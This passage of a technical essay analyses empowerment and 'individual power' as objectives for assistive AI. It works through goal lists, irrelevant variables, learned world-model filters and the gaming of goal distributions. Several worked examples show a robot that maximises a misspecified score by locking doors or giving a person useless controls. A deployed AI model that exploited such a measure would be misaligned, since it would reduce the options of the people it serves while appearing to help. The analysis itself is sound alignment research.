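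- If the only goal for the dial is the trivial one that every setting satisfies, it adds log₂ 1 = 0 bits. "Be in city 1 with the dial at any setting" is the same goal as "be in city 1".

The formula removes the dial only if the trivial goal is the only one listed, which means whoever writes the list must already have left out the dial's settings. Adding the trivial goal to the 1,024 settings slightly raises the result, from log₂ 1,024 to log₂ 1,025.

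The robot's choice can also depend on whether the list combines wishes into joint goals or counts them separately. Suppose room A has the dial, and a robot must either lock the door to city 2 or disable two of the dial's settings. If each goal combines a city with a setting, locking the door leaves 1 × 1,024 = 1,024 attainable goals and disabling the settings leaves 2 × 1,022 = 2,044, so the robot keeps the door open. If the list names the two cities and 1,024 settings as separate goals, locking the door leaves 1,025 and disabling the settings leaves 1,024, so the robot locks the door. With combined goals, the dial inflates the score without reducing the door's value, but with separate goals, it reduces the door's value to about 0.0014 bits.

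Listing every setting has a further effect when chance is involved. The table shows how many bits the reliable dial, the slipping dial and the random display each add as independent parts of the world:

| | Empowerment | Every setting or picture a goal, ζ = 1 | Every setting or picture a goal, ζ = 2 | Only the trivial goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable dial | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Slipping dial | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
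| Random display | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Heitzig and Potham consider ζ = 2 a natural choice partly because of this symmetry. Somebody who fully controls k outcomes scores log₂ k, and somebody facing a lottery among them scores −log₂ k, as though nature held the power instead. The negative score makes sense when people care about the outcomes. But it also means that a robot could raise the person's score by 10 bits just by freezing the picture on the display. Freezing it would not raise empowerment, so with a badly chosen list, individual power can reward a mistake that empowerment does not.

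### One goal in a thousand versions

Individual power can give misleading scores even without a dial. Suppose we replace the goal "be in city 1" with 1,000 goals, each to stand on a particular paving stone there, and anyone in the city can reach any stone. Room B now scores log₂ 1,000 and room A log₂ 1,001, both about 9.97 bits. Room A's lead has shrunk from 1 bit to 0.0014 bits.

The split can also reverse a ranking. A third room with doors to cities 2 and 3 but not city 1 scores 1 bit. Before the split, it would have ranked above room B, which offers only city 1. After the split, it scores almost 9 bits lower than room B. Raising the exponent doesn't help, because each of the thousand capabilities is 1, and 1 to any power is 1.

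In the 2026 appendix, Heitzig and Potham warn that a list of goals can distort the score, through error or manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. The imbalance can be large in a model from their 2025 supplement, where the world has N yes-or-no features and a goal specifies how some of them should be. They count one goal for each group of features, so a world with 20 features has 20 goals about a single feature and 184,756 about ten. If the person can attain them all, the single-feature goals make up only about one part in 52,000 of the sum.

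Heitzig and Potham considered giving the goals in this model different weights. A robot dividing money between two people splits it equally whether detailed goals weigh less or more. But both people have the same list of goals, so this result doesn't show how the robot would choose between one person's broad and detailed goals.

In the paving-stone example, giving each of the 1,000 variants a weight of one thousandth would restore the rooms' original scores, but the neutrality axiom forbids weights. Anyone who wants to keep the axiom has to avoid splitting goals, which requires the same judgement about what matters as setting weights would.

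### Making every state a goal

The 2026 appendix proposes doing without a separate list by making every state of the world model a goal. If no two courses of events lead to the same state, the score then follows from a simple recursion:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ P(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′) is the chance that the person reaches s′ if they want to. The 1 stands for the current state, which the person has already reached. The robot no longer has to repeat the calculation for every goal, which saves a great deal of computing. When different sequences of events can lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham keep the formula and treat every possible continuation of events as a goal.

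This brings back the count, as the board of useless switches shows. If the goals are the four rooms, the assistance policy scores 2 bits. The board policy makes none of them attainable, so its score is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which the version used by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues permits. With the recursion and no discounting, the goals are the present moment and every possible course of events over the next one, two or three steps. The board policy then has 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 attainable goals, or 9.19 bits, and the assistance policy has only 28, or 4.81 bits, so a robot that maximised this score would lock the doors.

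In 2025 Heitzig and Potham rejected goals that consist of single states. They considered such goals too specific for complex environments, and thought a list of them "would not behave well under world model refinements". If better sensors let the robot distinguish 1,024 patterns of dust, the list could grow 1,024-fold, but "be in city 1" would still be one goal. Their objection seems right, and the 2026 appendix doesn't answer it.

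Their 2025 experiment used a list between these extremes. A simulated person stood behind a locked door on a small grid, and each open cell was a possible goal for them. In five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The goals concerned only where the person stood, so the positions of the key and the robot didn't add to the count. The experiment is evidence that maximising individual power can lead to helpful behaviour, but it didn't test whether the measure filters out irrelevant variables, because the person had no useless control to gain or lose.

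### When individual power is at least empowerment

A theorem in the 2026 version, Proposition 3, compares the two measures directly. It assumes that:

- one person makes one choice, which leads to one of k final outcomes, possibly by chance
- the goals are exactly these outcomes, one goal for each
- the exponent ζ is 1
- the person is fully rational and always takes the action most likely to attain their goal

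Individual power is then at least as high as empowerment. The proof is short:

1. For each outcome s, let m(s) be the highest probability that any action gives it, and let Z be the sum of these probabilities. Individual power is log₂ Z.
2. Dividing each m(s) by Z gives a probability distribution q.
3. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is under q. The relative entropy between the action's outcomes and q, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, is therefore at most log₂ Z.
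4. The mutual information between actions and outcomes can't exceed the average of these relative entropies, so it can't exceed log₂ Z either.

The wire that flips one signal in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits and an individual power of log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits. In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, where every outcome was a goal, individual power averaged 1.23 bits and empowerment averaged 0.585 bits.

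For exponents above 1, individual power is at least the highest value of I(A;S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S|A), which is mutual information with a penalty for randomness. At ζ = 2, individual power equals this lower bound for both the slipping dial (8 − 2 = 6 bits) and the random display (0 − 10 = −10 bits).

The inequality can fail if people make mistakes. A reliable two-way switch gives 1 bit of empowerment, but someone who sets it correctly only 80% of the time has an individual power of log₂ 1.6, or 0.68 bits, when ζ = 1. For worlds with several steps, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture a similar result.

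The second assumption determines what the theorem means for irrelevant variables. When every outcome is a goal, individual power with ζ = 1 counts a rational person's control over a dial at least as much as empowerment does. When only the two cities are goals, room B has 0 bits of individual power and 10 bits of empowerment, so the inequality no longer holds. Individual power can therefore exclude the dial only in cases that the theorem doesn't cover.

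### Too many options for a fallible person

Individual power corrects one fault of counting, which is that more options always look better. Suppose a person chooses among k options, each of which attains a different goal, and picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how careful they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their chance of a mistake approaches zero.

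Each extra option adds a goal but makes every goal harder to attain. The score is highest when the robot offers k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, rounded to a whole number. If ζ = 2, the best number of options is about 19 for somebody with β = 3 and about 1,096 for somebody with β = 7.

The individual power measure ranks the large dial below the doors, but it still ranks smaller dials above them. If every end state is a goal, ζ = 2 and β = 3, the two doors score 0.86 bits and the 1,024-setting dial scores −1.40, so room A now ranks higher. But a dial with 19 settings scores 2.40 bits, and even one with three settings scores 1.31. A robot that can choose the dial would therefore give the person a smaller useless dial instead of the doors. This happens because the correction depends on how hard a setting is to pick, regardless of whether anyone cares about it.

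### Replacing the plain sum with a learned prior

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise between their approach and assistants that try to learn what people want. The robot would start out ignorant, update a probability p(g) for each goal as it watched the person, and replace the plain sum with an expected value:

log₂ Σ p(g) × C(s,g)^ζ

By changing how fast the robot learns and forgets, a designer could move it between purely empowering people and purely serving their apparent goals.

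In the two-rooms example, this is the logarithm of the goal-weighted average, so the ranking doesn't change. Room A still ranks first when q, the probability that the person wants a particular dial setting, is below one third. Splitting a goal into variants does no harm if its probability is divided among them. For example, a thousand paving-stone goals with probability 0.0005 each add up to the same 0.5 as "be in city 1".

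The plain sum also implies weights. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that individual power "carries no prior", but they also show that it equals log₂ N plus the logarithm of an average success rate over N equally likely goals. Leaving out the prior therefore ranks situations the same way as giving every listed goal equal probability. For a list of two cities and 1,024 dial settings, equal probabilities put q at 99.8%.

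A learned prior would probably be more accurate than this, but it gives less protection to goals the person doesn't currently seem to have. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the person wants city 1, room B scores only about 0.014 bits below room A, so the robot has little reason to keep the door to city 2 open. The robot's choices also affect what it learns. A person left in room B may turn the dial because there is nothing else to do. If the robot takes this as evidence of what they want, it could raise q above one third and conclude that room B was the better room.

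## When goal weighting removes an irrelevant variable, and when it does not

To test whether a measure gives credit for control over an irrelevant variable, we can split each state of a situation along a variable Y that the person can control, change nothing else, and recalculate the score. If Y is irrelevant, the score should stay the same.

Suppose somebody can go to either of two cities, and we add a dial with 1,024 settings that works the same way in both. The number of end states rises from 2 to 2,048:

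| Measure | Without the dial | With the dial | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 11 bits | no |
| Number of options on a menu | 2 | 2,048 | no |
| Effective empowerment, if the person visits both cities equally often | 1 bit | 1 to 11 bits | only if the person leaves the dial alone |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 2/3 | 2048/2049 | no |
| POWER, rewards depend only on the city | 2/3 | 2/3 | yes |
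| Individual power, every end state a goal | 1 bit | 11 bits | no |
| Individual power, the cities as goals | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes |
| Goal revelation, the cities as goals | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes |
| Channel capacity from actions to the city | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes |

POWER and individual power can each pass or fail, depending on how the goals are carried over when the states split. The score stays the same if "be in city 1" applies to all 1,024 new versions of city 1, but it rises if a rule creates new goals from the new list of states.

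The test requires the same score, not just the same ranking, because extra detail is rarely spread evenly across the options being compared. In the two-rooms example, only room B has the dial.

A measure can pass the test and still be bad. Goal revelation passes, but it also gives the highest possible score to the rewired doors that always lead to the wrong room.

### The exact condition

Write each state as a pair (x, y), where x is the value of the variables X that matter and y is the value of Y. A goal-weighted average of the best achievable results ignores Y if two things are true:

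- Every goal with positive weight depends only on X.
- The probability of each next value of X depends on the current x and the person's action, but not on y.

Anything can affect Y. The dial also gives the person new actions, and any effect these have on X must be one the person could already produce, for instance by waiting.

The proof compares plans that look at Y with plans that don't:

1. Take any plan, including one that checks the dial before each action.
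2. For each history of X, work out how often this plan chooses each action. Make a second plan that never looks at Y and picks actions at random with the same frequencies.
3. The next value of X doesn't depend on y, so both plans produce each history of X equally often.
4. The goals depend only on X, so both plans achieve each goal with the same probability.
5. The best result for each goal is therefore the same with or without Y, and so is the weighted average.

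The result holds for any number of settings and any weights.

Individual power uses a model of how people behave, so it needs a further condition: the irrelevant variable must not make mistakes more likely. Suppose somebody chooses among buttons by the rule used earlier for fallible people, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 7 and one button for each of two doors, they choose the right door 99.9% of the time. If the panel also has 1,024 buttons for the dial, they choose it only about 52% of the time. Individual power therefore falls even if the cities are the only goals. This result is fair, because the extra buttons do make it harder to get through the right door.

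### Choosing variables instead of goals

A designer can also exclude the dial by calculating channel capacity from the person's actions to X alone, as with the location-only sensor discussed earlier. If Y has no effect on X, the probabilities in this channel don't depend on y, so its capacity doesn't either. Room A then scores 1 bit and room B scores 0 bits, as they do under individual power with the two cities as goals.

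Measuring capacity only to X, the city, removes the dial, but only goal weights can account for the person wanting some cities more than others. Suppose the person wants city 1 with probability 0.9, city 2 with probability 0.09 and city 3 with probability 0.01. A room with doors to cities 1 and 2 and a room with doors to cities 2 and 3 each have a capacity of 1 bit to the city, but the goal-weighted average is 0.99 for the first room and 0.10 for the second.

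### When people care a little

Most variables matter at least a little to someone. Suppose each goal has the form v(X) + ε·w(X,Y), where v(X) is the value of X, the thing the person mainly cares about, w(X,Y) is how much they like the details Y, and ε is a small number.

If w always lies between −1 and 1, each plan's value is within ε of its value under v alone. The best value for each goal is therefore within ε of the best value of v, and the same is true of the weighted average. So control over Y adds at most 2ε, however many settings Y has. In the two-rooms example, room A leads by 0.5 when only the city matters, so no dial can reverse the ranking if ε is below 0.25.

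This assumes that v and w describe the final outcome or an average over time. If rewards add up with a discount factor γ, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 100 times as large when γ = 0.99.

The limit depends on w being bounded. Suppose instead that w is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) for each of N settings. Someone who can't choose the setting gets 0 on average, while someone who can gets the best of N draws, which averages at most √(2 ln N) and is close to that when N is large. Control over Y then adds about ε·√(2 ln N).

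For this to reach a full unit of v with ε = 0.01, √(2 ln N) has to be 100, so ln N has to be 5,000. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 7,200 bits. The table shows what control over Y adds when ε = 0.01:

| Control over Y | w between −1 and 1 | w drawn from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits (the dial) | at most 0.02 | about 0.03 |
| 200 bits (100 grains of dust) | at most 0.02 | about 0.16 |
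| 7,200 bits (3,600 grains of dust) | at most 0.02 | about 1 |

A dusty room has far more than 3,600 grains. But independent draws describe someone whose opinions about all the possible arrangements of the dust are unrelated to each other, and nobody has opinions like that.

People are more likely to have a small opinion about each detail, and those opinions add up faster. Suppose Y is a row of switches, and the person's liking for "on" and for "off" is a separate normal draw for each switch. Being able to set one switch adds 0.56ε on average. With ε = 0.01, about 177 switches add a full unit of v, rather than 7,200. If each switch has its own w between −1 and 1, m switches can add at most 2mε. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to limit the total for all minor details, as with the colours of cars.

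Individual power has no counterpart to ε. Every listed goal counts equally, so the list can't represent somebody's slight preference for having the dial at 7.

### Digits that open doors

The opposite mistake is to discard a variable that only looks irrelevant. Nobody cares which string of characters a password is, but the right string gives access to money, messages and medical records. Passwords, keys and account balances fail the second half of the exact condition because they affect what a person can do to X.

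Suppose a person in city 1 has a dial with 1,024 settings, and setting 617 unlocks a door to city 2. They know the code, and the dial is at some other setting. Setting the dial takes one step and walking through the door takes another. The person is equally likely to want city 1 or city 2 and stays in city 1 if that is the goal. The next table compares this dial with one that isn't connected to anything:

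| | Disconnected dial | Dial that opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, one step | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Empowerment, two steps | 10 bits | 10.0014 bits |
| Capacity to the city, one step | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Capacity to the city, two steps | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal-weighted average, one step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal-weighted average, two steps | 0.5 | 1 |

Over one step, none of the measures distinguishes between the two dials. Over two steps, both the goal-weighted average and the capacity to the city show that one dial is useful. Empowerment hardly changes, because city 2 adds only one end state to the other 1,024.

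The capacity to the city gives the right answer here because the calculation leaves the dial out of the result but keeps it in the model of how the world works. If the model left out the dial's exact setting as well, it would no longer show that the person can reliably unlock the door. For example, if the model recorded only whether the dial was in its upper or lower half, a person who chose the correct half would seem to have a 1 in 512 chance of unlocking the door.

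Discounting can have the same effect as a short horizon. Heitzig and Potham note that a smaller discount rate for the person gives more weight to goals the person can reach soon. If using a key takes ten steps, a discount rate of 0.99 preserves about 90% of the value of what the key opens, while a rate of 0.5 preserves about 0.1%.

To find everything that matters as a means, one can start with the variables in the goals, add every variable that affects them, and repeat until none are left to add. In the example, this adds the dial. But not all 1,024 settings need to be kept separate, because every setting except 617 has the same effect. *Bisimulation*, a standard method of simplifying decision problems, merges states that give the same reward and lead to the same groups of states under each action. For this door, it keeps only whether the dial is set to 617. With several goals, two states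 can merge only if they are equivalent for every goal, so if every state is a goal, none can merge.

A long horizon also has a disadvantage, because almost everything affects everything else slightly. Suppose the setting of Y changes the probability of any result for X at the next step by at most δ. Over T steps, it can change the probability of achieving a goal by at most T × δ. With δ = 0.001, this limit is 1 percentage point over ten steps, but over a thousand steps it reaches 100 and no longer rules anything out. A long horizon may therefore bring back many of the details that the designer wanted to remove.

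### Programs that learn which variables to keep

Artificial agents that learn from camera images also have to sort useful variables from useless ones. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of someone who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain responds to the person and affects the light. A bird outside flies away when the curtain moves, but doesn't affect the light. The weather affects the light but doesn't respond to the person, and a distant plane neither responds to the person nor affects the light.

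Their method learns a world model, a program that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change, and divides it into three parts:

- **x** contains what the agent needs in order to choose its actions.
- **y** changes by itself and doesn't affect x, although it may add something to the reward.
- **z** can depend on everything, including the agent's actions, but affects nothing except itself.

The bird and the disconnected dial both belong in z, which meets the same conditions as Y in the proof above. A key has to stay in x, because it affects other things in x.

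Putting everything into x would also satisfy these rules. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise information in x more heavily than information in the other parts during training, so that the program keeps only necessary information in x.

The method also discards the weather, since opening the curtain is the best plan whether or not the sun is shining. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) cite later theoretical work showing that agents need all variables that affect the reward, including those they can't control. The disagreement seems largely about whether such variables only add to the reward. A storm that makes one city the better choice changes what the person should do, so it would have to stay in x. Wang and colleagues themselves say that a sailor shouldn't ignore the wind.

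Wang and colleagues report that agents using their method controlled simulated robots better than agents using raw observations or earlier methods. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models (2024)*, which proposes a competing method, describes the performance of Wang and colleagues' method amid distractions as moderate and more variable.

Jha and colleagues add a similar division to a large world model already trained to predict video. They sort its internal representation into four groups, based on whether each part is controllable and whether it is relevant to reward. Only the controllable groups receive the agent's action, and a reward predictor uses only the reward-relevant groups.

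Jha and colleagues tested the result on 20 tasks, with scores scaled so that random actions give 0 and an expert gives 1. The average rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks. It rose from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions, mainly because of tasks with a new background or a new object, but scores fell on all three tasks with a new maze layout. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions. They ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

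They also changed the background of two tasks while keeping everything else the same. In the new representation, 79% and 74% of the resulting change fell in the groups meant for irrelevant information, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original representation. This is a clear improvement, but about a quarter of the change still reached the reward-relevant groups. The agent didn't control the background, so the test is closer to the random display in room B than to the dial.

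This method may handle variables that matter only as means poorly. Jha and colleagues train the reward-relevant groups to predict the current reward. A key earns no reward until somebody uses it, so it could end up in a group labelled irrelevant. The agent might still use the key, because the part of the model that predicts the future takes all four groups as input. But a designer who deleted the "irrelevant" groups to save space could lose the information about the key.

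Wang and colleagues' method learns from one reward function at a time, so a birdwatcher and somebody who wanted sunlight would need separate models. Jha and colleagues train a single model on 200 tasks, each with its own rewards, so the same reward-relevant groups have to work for every task. Similarly, a model for a whole goal distribution would have to keep whatever matters to any goal with more than negligible weight.

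### Filters that need no goals

Other methods sort variables without any reward. *CF-JEPA (2026)* divides a world model's representation into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and uses only the controllable part to plan how to reach a goal image. *From Pixels to Factors (2025)* describes a method that finds variables an agent can control independently of each other. In three simple games, the variables it found from images matched those in an expert-designed description.

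For the curtain example, the methods aim to do the following:

| | Curtain | Bird | Weather | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | keep | drop | keep | drop |
| *Denoised MDPs* | keep | drop | drop | drop |
| *CF-JEPA* | keep | keep | drop | drop |

Methods based on controllability keep the dial for the same reason they keep the bird. A dial that works separately from everything else is an ideal example of an independently controllable variable. These methods also keep keys, which a filter based on immediate reward might drop. The methods could be a useful first step, since it's much easier for a person to say which of twenty variables matter than to assign weights to a million states.

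A coarse sensor that doesn't detect Y passes the refinement test, but somebody has to know which differences it can safely miss. Temporal distance, the number of steps between states, gives the dial that opens the door a small advantage, because city 2 is two steps away and every setting is one step away. But the useless slow-turning dial described earlier would get far more weight. In general, none of these filters can replace information about goals, because a useless dial and a combination lock can look and move the same way.

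### Who sets the goal distribution?

If goals determine which variables count, whoever lists the goals has considerable influence over the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state this limitation for their own figures, which change with the list of goals and don't account for goals outside it.

People also come to want things that no one expected. A goal distribution can allow for this by reserving a small share of the weight for unknown goals, spread evenly over all states. With a 5% share spread over the dial settings, room A scores 0.95 and room B scores 0.525, so the dial doesn't outweigh the doors. But if two rooms have the same doors and only one has a dial, the room with the dial scores 0.05 higher. This seems a sensible way to use the argument for counting. The reserve must be a fixed share of the total, because giving each dial setting the same weight as each city would let the dial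 outweigh the doors again.

Goals that few people share are harder to protect because they have little effect on a goal-weighted average, even when they matter greatly to the people who have them. Suppose an architect can add either a ramp or a more attractive lobby to a building with stairs at the entrance. One visitor in a hundred can't climb stairs. Being able to enter is worth 1, and the lobby adds 0.02 for everyone who gets in. The ramp raises the average by 0.01 and the lobby raises it by about 0.02, so the average is higher with the lobby.

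One response is to calculate a score for each person and then combine the scores in a way that favours those with the least. Heitzig and Potham do this with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum runs over people, I is each person's individual power, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. They prove that if one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k others who start with 1 bit can compensate for it, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to 99 others therefore requires ξ to be at least about 6.65.

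"Be inside the building" is a common goal, so the list doesn't need a special goal for the visitor who can't climb stairs. An accurate model of what each person can do will show that this visitor can't attain it. But some minorities have goals that others don't share, such as taking part in a particular form of worship. If the list omits those goals, combining the scores differently won't account for them.

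Heitzig and Potham hope to derive possible goals from the general knowledge of human goals already in large language models, without collecting data about individuals. This could produce a broader list than one designer would write. But a model trained mostly on text may give little weight to goals that people rarely write about, and the people affected may have no way to correct this.

The person or company being scored also has an incentive to choose a list of goals that raises the score. Suppose a service lets its users attain six of ten possible goals. If its score is the average success rate, removing the four unattainable goals from the list raises it from 0.6 to 1 without helping anyone. Removing them doesn't change individual power, because unattainable goals add nothing to its sum. But listing each of the six attainable goals in two versions raises individual power by 1 bit, while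 the average over those goals stays the same.

An operator who knows the formula can therefore work out which kind of change to make. Under either formula, it would help if somebody other than the operator wrote the list, published it before the assessment and let users propose additions. Assessors could also recalculate the score with several plausible lists and report when the ranking changes. Measures that count states need similar precautions, since an operator who can choose the sensors can decide which differences count.
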